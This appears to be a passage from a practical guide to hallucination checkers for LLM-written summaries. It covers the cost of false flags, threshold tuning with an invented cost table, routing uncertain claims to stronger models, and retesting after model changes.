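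The same thing happens with real data. Of the 16,371 claims in RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, 1,269 are unsupported. GauntletScore catches 90.8% of these but wrongly flags 15.1% of the supported claims, so only about a third of its flags are correct. Decision model A has a lower balanced accuracy, but nearly half of its flags are correct. GauntletScore catches about 150 more unsupported claims than decision model A, but also wrongly flags almost 1,200 more supported ones.

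Paying people to read the flags can cost more than running the checker. The annotators who checked MiniCheck's training pairs took about 100 seconds per pair. At that speed, reading 14,000 flags would take 389 hours and cost about $11,700 at an assumed $30 an hour. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of the supported claims instead of 10% would save about $4,000 in reading time, several times what GPT-6 Astra costs for the whole job. Readers may also stop taking flags seriously if two out of three are false.

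### Setting a threshold

Most verifiers and decision models return a probability that the source supports the claim, and the usual rule is to flag the claim if this is below 0.5. That threshold isn't necessarily right for a particular domain. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* recommends that users consider tuning it, although its own ranking doesn't use tuned thresholds. Tuning the threshold for each dataset raised the score of SummaC-CV, an older NLI-based checker, from 62.1 to 71.3, but raised MiniCheck's only from 74.7 to 75.1.

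One way to choose a threshold is to run the checker on the labelled development pairs, compute r and f at several thresholds, and then estimate what the errors would cost given the share of unsupported claims in a random sample. In this invented example, 5% of 10,000 claims are unsupported, and reading a flagged claim costs $1 and always reveals whether it is supported. The last three columns give the total cost of reading flagged claims and missing errors, at three different costs per missed error.

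| Flag below | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Miss costs $5 | Miss costs $20 | Miss costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 3% | $1,385 | $3,635 | $15,635 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 8% | $1,560 | $2,685 | $8,685 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 25% | $2,975 | $3,350 | $5,350 |

The best threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.95 as the weight on missed errors increases. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy in the table, 0.80, is best only for the middle weight.

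The chosen threshold will look better on the development pairs than on new ones. A study by do Rosario and Atef measured this effect for a threshold for passing claims from Jev to GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 75.8 on the claims they had used to choose the threshold, but 74.1 when they chose it on some claims and scored it on others. The reported figures should therefore come from the final test set.

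### Passing uncertain claims on

A user can set two thresholds instead of one. For example, the program could accept a claim if its probability of support is at least 0.95, return it to the writer if it is below 0.30, and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. This saves money only if most of the cheaper checker's errors are on claims it scores between the two thresholds.

When Do Rosario and Atef passed Jev's least confident claims to GPT-6 Astra, the combination was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra alone for a third of the price. But passing on a similar number of claims at random worked just as well. Jev alone was only 0.8 points less accurate, which was not a significant difference, at a sixty-first of the cost. The combination approved 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra and 23% for Jev. Anyone building such a system should compare it with random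 selection, which takes a few lines of code.

Agreement between two good checkers can be a more useful signal. In GauntletScore's test, two decision models both confidently accepted a fifth of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct, whereas accepting every claim in the test would have been correct 78% of the time. The program sent the remaining claims to a third model instead of treating disagreement as a verdict. The rule that required DeBERTa and a language model to agree did treat disagreement as a verdict, and it lowered accuracy.

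A person should also read a random sample of the claims that the program accepted, because the flagged claims don't include the errors it missed. In the example with 100,000 claims, about one accepted claim in 170 is unsupported. If a reader finds no errors in 300 accepted claims, the true error rate among accepted claims is probably below 1%.

### Testing again after a change

A hosted model can change without any action by the user. Do Rosario and Atef requested a fixed version of Jev every time because the software's default name can later point to a newer version. Kim and colleagues warn that scores they collected from hosted models in May and September 2026 cannot safely be compared, because the services had changed. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same request. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them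 where its confidence was low.

Users can keep a set of labelled pairs and record the checker's verdict and probability for each, along with the model version, prompt and threshold. After any change, they can rerun the set and count how many verdicts differ. At Jev's rate, about 5 of 200 would differ even between identical runs. If more than that differ, users can read the pairs whose verdicts changed and set the threshold again. After several adjustments, the set needs fresh pairs.

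Old pairs can't show problems with new documents, so someone has to label a new sample if a hospital changes its note template or starts checking letters from another department. The same applies when a different model writes the summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 figures from the company Vectara in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising documents. Switching between them could nearly triple the share of unsupported claims.

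Between tests, a change in the share of claims that the checker flags gives an early warning. In the example, the share was 14%. If it rose to 18%, unsupported claims might have doubled from 5% to 10% of the total, or the checker might have started flagging 14% of supported claims instead of 10%. Reading fifty of the new flags usually shows which happened, because about half would be correct in the first case and only a quarter in the second.
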